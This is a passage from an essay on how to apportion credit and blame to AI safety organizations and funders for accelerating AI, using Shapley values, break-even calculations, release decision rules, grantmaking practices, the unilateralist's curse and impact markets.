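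The shares also depend on how people are grouped. In the invented example, the introducer's value was 0.15 when the founders counted as one contributor. If there are three founders, all necessary and counted separately, that value falls to 0.075, even though the introduction is the same. Defenders of the Singularity Institute therefore have a reason to list Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman separately, and critics to list them together. Two safety organizations that were both necessary for some harm could reduce their combined share by merging.

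Grouping contributors differently does not always change the practical conclusion. Sempere imagines a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders, which lead 500,000 more people to use a government's vaccination programme. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations at 40 cents each. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share is about 45,000 at $2.20 each. The government's own cost is at least $17 per vaccination under either grouping, so the charity remains the better value. A critic of a safety organization could likewise group the contributors in several reasonable ways and check whether the conclusion changes.

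Another weakness is that Shapley values ignore effort. In one of the puzzles, Phil shouts to Emma that puppies are drowning, then stands and watches while she saves all 30. Neither would have saved any without the other, so each gets credit for 15. Similarly, someone who spends a few minutes making an introduction gets as large a share as the founders who spend years building the company, if both were necessary. Many people would think that unfair, and Sempere himself would like a rule that gives more credit to people who do more of the work.

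### Replacement, fading and hindsight

**Replacement** means that someone else would have done much the same thing. It often reduces an organization's counterfactual effect to a short acceleration, and sometimes to nothing. Sempere imagines ten people who each publish a copy of GPT-2, where the first copy does all the damage, 10 million units. If any one of them had not published, the damage would still have happened, so each person's counterfactual effect is zero. The Shapley value instead assigns 1 million units of damage to each.

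The counterfactual method does not have to excuse all ten. Parfit held that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. For example, if two gunmen shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed, each gunman's counterfactual effect is zero, but nobody concludes that both are innocent.

How to divide the blame is less clear if the ten copies appear one after another. Sempere argued in 2019 that the order in which people act should not affect their shares. But in a 2020 post, he considered a rescue that needs four people and gave no credit to a fifth who joins after seeing the others start. By that reasoning, the first person to publish GPT-2 would bear all the blame and the other nine none, at least if they knew about the first copy.

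Shapley values can also spread blame to people who did nothing. In another of Sempere's examples, a job produces 100 units of value and three people could do it equally well. The employer's Shapley value is 75 and each candidate's is 8.33, including the two who are not hired. If the job is making larger models at OpenAI, two rejected programmers share the blame for what the third builds. The defence that OpenAI would have hired somebody else is a claim about counterfactual effects, and the Shapley value is not a convincing reason to reject it.

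**Fading** means that an early push has less effect on the final date than it had at first. Suppose powerful AI requires both a research result and enough chips, so it arrives on whichever date is later. A safety organization accidentally brings the research result forward from year 10 to year 8. (These dates are invented too.)

| Chips ready in | AI arrives without the push | AI arrives with the push | Acceleration |
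|---|---|---|---|
| Year 7 | Year 10 | Year 8 | 2 years |
| Year 9 | Year 10 | Year 9 | 1 year |
| Year 11 | Year 11 | Year 11 | None |

The organization did the same thing in all three cases, but its effect ranged from two years to nothing because of chips it had no influence over. An early success may also move the final date by more than two years if it attracts investors who pay for more chips, because the chips then arrive sooner too.

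**Hindsight** is the problem of judging a choice by a result that nobody could have foreseen. Shapley values and counterfactual effects are both calculated from what happened, so a careless person who was lucky gets less blame than a careful person who was unlucky. Sempere suggests averaging a person's Shapley value over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If someone reasonably saw a 1 per cent chance that an introduction would start a harmful race, and their share of the blame for that race would be 0.15, their expected share is 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015.

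The probabilities could be those the person believed or those a better-informed judge would have used. Using the person's own beliefs is more lenient toward people who meant well but understood little. But Sempere warns that rewarding anything other than results may encourage incompetence. A safety organization should not get a better record because it understood AI companies poorly.

### An introduction, a dataset and a test report

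Hindsight is the main problem in judging Yudkowsky's introduction of Hassabis to Thiel. The rough estimate that Yudkowsky and the Summit brought DeepMind's founding forward by two years already allows for replacement. If the introduction, the founders and Thiel were all necessary for that gain, each has a Shapley value of eight months, a third of the two years. Multiplying the two years by the 0.15 from the invented example would count replacement twice.

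Yudkowsky could have foreseen in 2010 that he was helping a company that wanted to build AGI, but he could hardly have foreseen OpenAI. A fair judgement would hold him responsible for his share of DeepMind's head start, but for much less of the race that followed. The five years between his help and OpenAI's founding also reduce his share of the blame for that race.

Judging EleutherAI for releasing the Pile, its training dataset, hardly depends on hindsight, because EleutherAI acknowledged the danger when it published the data. The most important question is how easily developers could have replaced the Pile, because a company like Meta could soon have collected similar text itself. Estimating EleutherAI's share of the blame would mean working out how long each developer that used the Pile would have taken to find or make something as good.

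EleutherAI also had to decide before it knew what others would publish. Suppose two other groups each had an independent 50 per cent chance of releasing an equally good dataset soon. There would then be a 25 per cent chance that neither did, and that such a dataset was available only because EleutherAI released one. If both groups did publish, EleutherAI's release would look harmless afterwards, but EleutherAI would still have taken that risk.

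Testers could foresee the harm a favourable test report might do, as Apollo's 2023 warning shows. Replacement reduces the effect of any one report, since several outside bodies may test the same model and the company can cite whichever report it likes. Fading probably reduces it more, because a report on one model is out of date when the next model appears a few months later, and reassuring a legislature that was not going to act in those months does no harm. The exception is a report that arrives just before a close vote, because a bill that fails may not come back for years.

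The reassurance from a steady supply of favourable reports may not fade in the same way, because each new report renews it. Anyone judging the practice should therefore follow Parfit and consider the reports together, comparing a world with outside testing to one without it. Somebody would have to measure that difference before using the Shapley value to divide the total harm.

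## Weighing harms against research output

A donor who has worked out how far an organization accelerated AI still has to compare that harm with the good its research did. Suppose the research lowers the chance of a catastrophe by r percentage points. Each month of acceleration raises that chance by h points, because people have a month less to prepare. Harm and benefit cancel when the acceleration, in months, equals

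r / h

Any longer acceleration means the organization did more harm than good. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates, and assume that r is 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000.

| Added risk per month lost (h) | Break-even acceleration | What ten years of delay would be worth at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 points | 5 months | 0.24 points |
| 0.02 points | Half a month | 2.4 points |
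| 0.1 points | About 3 days | 12 points |

The research is equally good in every row, so the verdict depends on h, which nobody has measured. The last column may help readers choose a value. If every month counts equally, someone who sets h at 0.1 believes that ten more years of preparation would cut the chance of catastrophe by 12 percentage points.

In the dispute over RLHF, Christiano guessed that he had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, while his critic's figures implied at least four weeks. If the research lowered the risk by 0.01 points, whether it did more good than harm depends on h, the points of risk added by each month of acceleration. If h is 0.002, the research did more good than harm even at four weeks. If h is 0.02, it was beneficial by Christiano's estimate but harmful by his critic's. If h is 0.1, it barely broke even at three days and did much more harm than good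 at four weeks.

People who are unsure about h should average the values of h, not the break-even times. If each row is equally likely, the average h is about 0.041 and the break-even time is about a week. Averaging the three break-even times would give almost two months, which is far too lenient because most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that h is high.

The rule depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. A pessimist whose estimates are both ten times as large as an optimist's gets the same answer, so the two can disagree about how dangerous AI is and still agree about a grant. But h is unlikely to stay constant. Losing a month just before powerful AI arrives, when thousands of people could use the time, probably does more harm than losing a month in 2010. For people who think that delay does more harm than good, h is negative and acceleration counts as a benefit. The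 rule also leaves out harms other than acceleration, such as false reassurance from a test.

### Papers are easier to count than harms

Research output is easier to measure than capability spillovers because each paper has a title, a date and a citation count. Spillovers usually happen inside companies that have no reason to report them. AI21 Labs, for example, confirmed only privately that it had trained a model on the Pile. Prevented harms are even harder to see. If researchers withhold a result because it would make training cheaper, the public record just has one paper fewer.

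Suppose two groups make the same ten discoveries, each of which lowers the risk by 0.001 points if published. Publishing one of them would also bring powerful AI forward by a month, which adds h points of risk. The first group publishes all ten. The second publishes six, withholding the dangerous result and three others it is unsure about. If h is 0.02, the first group has raised the risk by 0.01 points and the second has lowered it by 0.006. A reviewer who counts papers will still prefer the first group.

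Critics can have the opposite bias. The founding of OpenAI is at least as visible as any paper, and a review that begins with the famous scandals will give too little weight to years of modest research. Trazzi tried to score EleutherAI by listing harms and benefits side by side, but still had to guess every number.

Funders have the same difficulty with their own records. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for work on AI and other long-run dangers, told a prospective donor that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants very well but was working on it. The manager could not have listed the ten worst. Reviewers could ask staff at AI companies which outside research they had used, and ask organizations to show them in confidence what they had withheld. Both would take more effort than looking up citations.

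### MIRI stops publishing

AI researchers normally post their papers online for anyone to read, but MIRI tried to prevent spillovers by keeping its research secret. On Thanksgiving Day 2018 it announced that most of its results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because a particular safety benefit was likely. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

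Nate Soares (2018) explained the policy in *2018 update our new research directions*. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal, partly by looking for a new foundation for machine learning that people could understand and direct more easily. Soares could not predict whether success would also help people build more capable systems.

MIRI should publish its ideas as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors. Interval arithmetic makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so discovering it would not speed up AI. Publishing might do harm if the ideas were more like probability theory, which cannot recognize a picture of a cat but which the inventors of machine learning relied on throughout. It might take five or ten years to find out which kind they were. Soares added that the danger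 was smaller if existing methods were already close to powerful AI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence anyone.

He also thought secrecy would help the researchers themselves. They had been shying away from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. He expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's work on balance, as well as limiting the harm.

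Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, get useful criticism and help researchers elsewhere, and prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support. MIRI could accept these drawbacks partly because it was less short of money than before. The policy allowed exceptions, and at least one researcher got MIRI's agreement to keep a whole line of work public.

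In the break-even rule, secrecy lowers the acceleration almost to zero, but it can also lower r, because research that is never shared cannot make anyone else's AI safer. Soares meant to release the ideas once they were clear enough to be useful. Until then, outsiders could see neither the harm nor the benefit. When MIRI turned towards policy and outreach, one commenter on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* praised its humility and agreed that technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time. But people who had never seen the unpublished research could not tell whether MIRI's idea was bad or just needed more time.

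Anthropic's redactions to METR's report left readers with a similar difficulty. A donor could ask an independent expert to read the secret work under a confidentiality agreement. This is more practical for a small research institute than for an AI company, though the donor still has to trust the expert.

### Four rules applied to an open model

Suppose a nonprofit is deciding whether to publish a new model's weights. The release would help safety researchers, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 points. It has a 90 per cent chance of not speeding up AI development and a 10 per cent chance of bringing powerful AI forward by two months. If h is 0.02, the expected harm is 0.1 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.004 points. These numbers and the limits in the table are again invented.

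| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value: act if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm | 0.01 − 0.004 = 0.006 | Publish |
| Ceiling: add no more than 0.005 points of expected risk a year | 0.004 is below the ceiling | Publish, but not a second such model that year |
| Veto: refuse anything with more than a 5% chance of causing a month's acceleration | The chance is 10% | Do not publish |
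| Stricter standard for causing harm: count harm three times | 0.01 − 3 × 0.004 = −0.002 | Do not publish |

**Expected value** uses all the information, but it is only as accurate as the estimates. An organization that wants to publish will be tempted to exaggerate the benefit. If the true benefit is less than two-fifths of the nonprofit's estimate, the release does more harm than good.

A **ceiling** doesn't require anyone to estimate the benefit, which is often the hardest number to know. But because it ignores the benefit, it would stop an extremely valuable project that went slightly over the limit. It also has to cover the whole field to work well, since ten organizations that each stay just below this ceiling can together add 0.05 points of risk every year.

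A **veto** suits cases where people can recognize a disaster but cannot estimate the average outcome. It needs a threshold, because almost anything could end badly. In the discussion with the Long-Term Future Fund's manager, another participant listed ways even a promising alignment grant could backfire. For example, it might attract a researcher who later does enormous harm, or prevent a small accident that would have frightened governments into acting. A funder who refused every project that could conceivably lead to disaster would fund no safety research, which also has a serious downside.

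The stricter standard reflects a common moral belief that it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull someone out. The standard seems especially apt here because the people a release endangers never agreed to it. The objection is that a catastrophe is just as bad for its victims whether somebody caused it or failed to prevent it. The weight of three is also arbitrary, and the nonprofit would publish at any weight below 2.5.

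The rules disagree much less if the nonprofit has another option, such as giving the weights only to safety researchers it has vetted. Suppose this keeps four-fifths of the benefit of publishing, and a leak would do as much harm as publication. If the chance of a leak is below one half, restricted access satisfies all four rules and has a higher expected value than publishing. An organization can't take that condition for granted, as the leak of Meta's LLaMA showed. Still, an organization that compares publishing only with doing nothing may overlook its best option.

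### What funders say they do

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* explains that the fund's managers used their own "subjective worldviews" to judge whether each grant was a good enough use of a limited budget. This approach is closest to expected-value reasoning, though the managers did not necessarily write down the numbers.

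Speaking personally, the manager who could not list the worst grants told the donor that giving to the fund was not "definitely net positive", and doubted that any action meant to improve the long-term future had much more than a 60 or 70 per cent chance of doing so. The manager warned that these figures might change a good deal with more thought.

Many slightly favourable grants may not add up to a safe bet, as the manager explained by comparing them to biased coins. By simple arithmetic, if 100 independent grants each have a 60 per cent chance of doing one unit of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing one unit of harm, the chance that the total is positive is about 97 per cent. Adding one grant with a 10 per cent chance of doing 50 units of harm lowers that to about 88 per cent. If instead the original 100 all depend on the same belief about AI and succeed or fail together, the chance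 is only 60 per cent. The manager thought that a single grant could well dominate the total and that the grants were highly but not perfectly correlated.

The manager also thought it very likely that the wider movement had caused some of the worst capability spillovers of the previous decade, and gave Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel as an example. Another participant attributed this harm to community members who worked directly on capabilities and found reasons to justify doing so, and almost none of it to safety research. The manager largely agreed, but named RLHF as the strongest candidate for harm from technical safety work. If both are right, a funder can do more to prevent spillovers by asking where its grantees will work next than by inspecting their papers.

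Some of the same managers also make grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which has written criteria. Its *Our grantmaking process* points out that when an investment fails, an investor usually loses only the money, whereas a bad grant can do active harm. The fund therefore tries to screen out grants with a "sufficiently high probability of large downside risks". It names two such risks, significantly speeding up AI progress and making dangerous AI look safe. This is a veto, although the fund does not say how high the probability must be to trigger it.

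The fund's scoring instead uses an average. One manager scores an application from −5 to +5, others may add their own scores, and the fund approves the application if the average exceeds a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. If four managers give +5 and one gives −5 because they think the project could seriously accelerate AI, the average is 3, which could be enough for approval. The fund would then reject the application over that manager's concern only if it also applied its screen separately.

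EA Funds, which housed the Long-Term Future Fund, has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund promises money that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives a typical grant size of $10,000 to $150,000. The launch announcement says the fund expects most grants to achieve little and a few great successes to make up for the rest. The announcement states no rule about grants that might do harm. This omission matters because tolerating failure is sensible when a failed grant has no effect, but not when it makes AI arrive sooner. The fund has promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, and has asked donors to judge it by them.

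Donors have little independent advice in the meantime. According to *Effective Altruism Funds*, Giving What We Can had not yet evaluated the new fund, though it had examined the old one in 2023 and decided to rely on it. Coefficient Giving expects to direct much larger sums, about $1 billion in AI grants from its main funding partner in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

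A former head of an advocacy group complained that the largest of these funders applied no formal criteria to most AI policy grants. In earlier work on homelessness, he had used published scoring sheets that awarded points for results such as getting clients health insurance. Written criteria would at least show applicants and donors what a funder values. But awarding points for measurable results would also strengthen the bias towards countable output unless the funder subtracted points for likely harms, which it could do even if it had to guess their size.

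### One optimist is enough

Harmful projects can get money even if most funders judge well, because a project needs only one funder to say yes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. When several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each estimates its value with some error, whoever is most optimistic goes ahead. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and Thomas Austin did so in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

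In the model, N people consider a project whose true value is V. Each sees V plus a random error, and acts if the total is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, the chance that at least one person acts is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose the project is harmful, with a value of −1, and the funders' estimates of its value have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single funder would wrongly support it 16 per cent of the time. Even if no funder is greedy or biased, the chance that at least one supports it is about 50 per cent with four funders and 82 per cent with ten.

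Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share what they know, hold a vote, or ask themselves how a vote would go. If they cannot communicate, each can demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, where good and bad projects are equally common, someone acting alone should go ahead whenever they estimate the project's value to be above zero. With four people, each should go ahead only if their estimate is at least 1. A funder can imagine being the only one in favour, which would probably mean that the others had seen the same application and thought worse of it.

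That question matters when new donors arrive. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote that many of the projects existing funders turned down seemed harmful to those funders or had little upside. A new donor who looks for neglected projects will find many of these. But some rejected projects are good, and a donor with the same friends and beliefs as the existing funders would miss them.

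Much of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money is going through Lightcone Commons, a shared platform described in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Evaluators rank the projects, each funder decides how far to rely on each evaluator, and funders who want the same project split the cost. This helps people share information, but the description mentions no way for a funder who thinks a project is harmful to stop another from paying for it. A commenter noted that many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money. If people share a mistaken belief, a vote among them won't correct the resulting error.

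Giving every reviewer a veto would create the opposite problem. In the same model, if any of five reviewers can block a project that is truly worth +1, at least one will do so 58 per cent of the time (arithmetic). Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. A majority vote avoids both errors better than letting any one reviewer approve or block a project.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own principle: history seems full of people who were right to defy their peers, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a little recklessness did them good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the same history as a reason to reject their advice. Neither side has a fair sample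 of unilateral acts to show who is right.

The model fits EleutherAI only partly. Several developers could have released a large language model and did not, but their decisions are weak evidence about whether release would be good for the world, because a company that sells access to its model has a commercial reason to keep it private. The opinions of people with nothing to sell, such as those at MIRI who reportedly persuaded Leahy to withhold his copy of GPT-2, were better evidence.

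### Paying for success without charging for harm

Another problem arises when funders reward projects after seeing how they turned out. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* describes a formal version in which someone with an idea for a charity sells shares in it to investors seeking a profit. If the project works, a philanthropist buys the shares, and the investors are paid for having spotted it. Supporters hope this will save funders the work of judging thousands of proposals in advance.

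*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* points out that shares in a project that did terrible harm are worth nothing, the same as shares in a harmless failure. A project with a 10 per cent chance of doing $1 million worth of good and a 90 per cent chance of doing $2 million worth of harm has an expected value to the world of −$1.7 million. But if a philanthropist will pay $1 million for the success, the shares are worth $100,000 at the start, and an investor who can launch the project for less than that expects a profit. A critic in a related discussion applied the point to OpenAI. If investors saw a 10 per cent chance that some future funder would pay $1 billion to reward its creation, the shares would be worth $100 million even if everyone thought that founding it was a mistake.

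Philanthropists could promise to pay no more for a project than its expected value before it began, given its risks. That promise is hard to keep after a project succeeds, because success makes the gamble look wiser than it was. Every buyer would also have to be careful, and the unilateralist's curse makes this problem worse because investors need only one careless buyer.

Commenters proposed that project founders put down a deposit, which they would lose if the project did harm. A deposit large enough to deter anyone from risking a catastrophe would exclude most people who want to start a charity. Others preferred compulsory insurance, with premiums based on the risk at the start. Insurers would then have a reason to estimate harms carefully, but someone would still have to decide afterwards how much harm a project had done. Insurance also would not work for human extinction, because no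 insurer could pay for it and no claimants would survive.

Denis Drescher, who was running a small market of this kind with two colleagues, replied that prizes already reward success without punishing harm, and do not routinely cause disasters. His comparison also shows that existing prizes share the problem. His team could delete any project from its market or shut the market down, which are sensible precautions for a small experiment.

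Ordinary grants create a weaker version of the same incentive. An organization whose gamble succeeds can expect more money, better recruits and a good reputation. If the gamble speeds up AI, its funders normally do no more than stop funding it, and they may not even do that, as Epoch's continued funding after Mechanize shows. Funders cannot easily recover money already spent on salaries, but they can list the main ways a project might do harm before they approve it, return to that list before renewing the grant, and publish their worst grants alongside their best. In such a review, an organization that warned its funder early and changed course should rate higher than one that was merely lucky.
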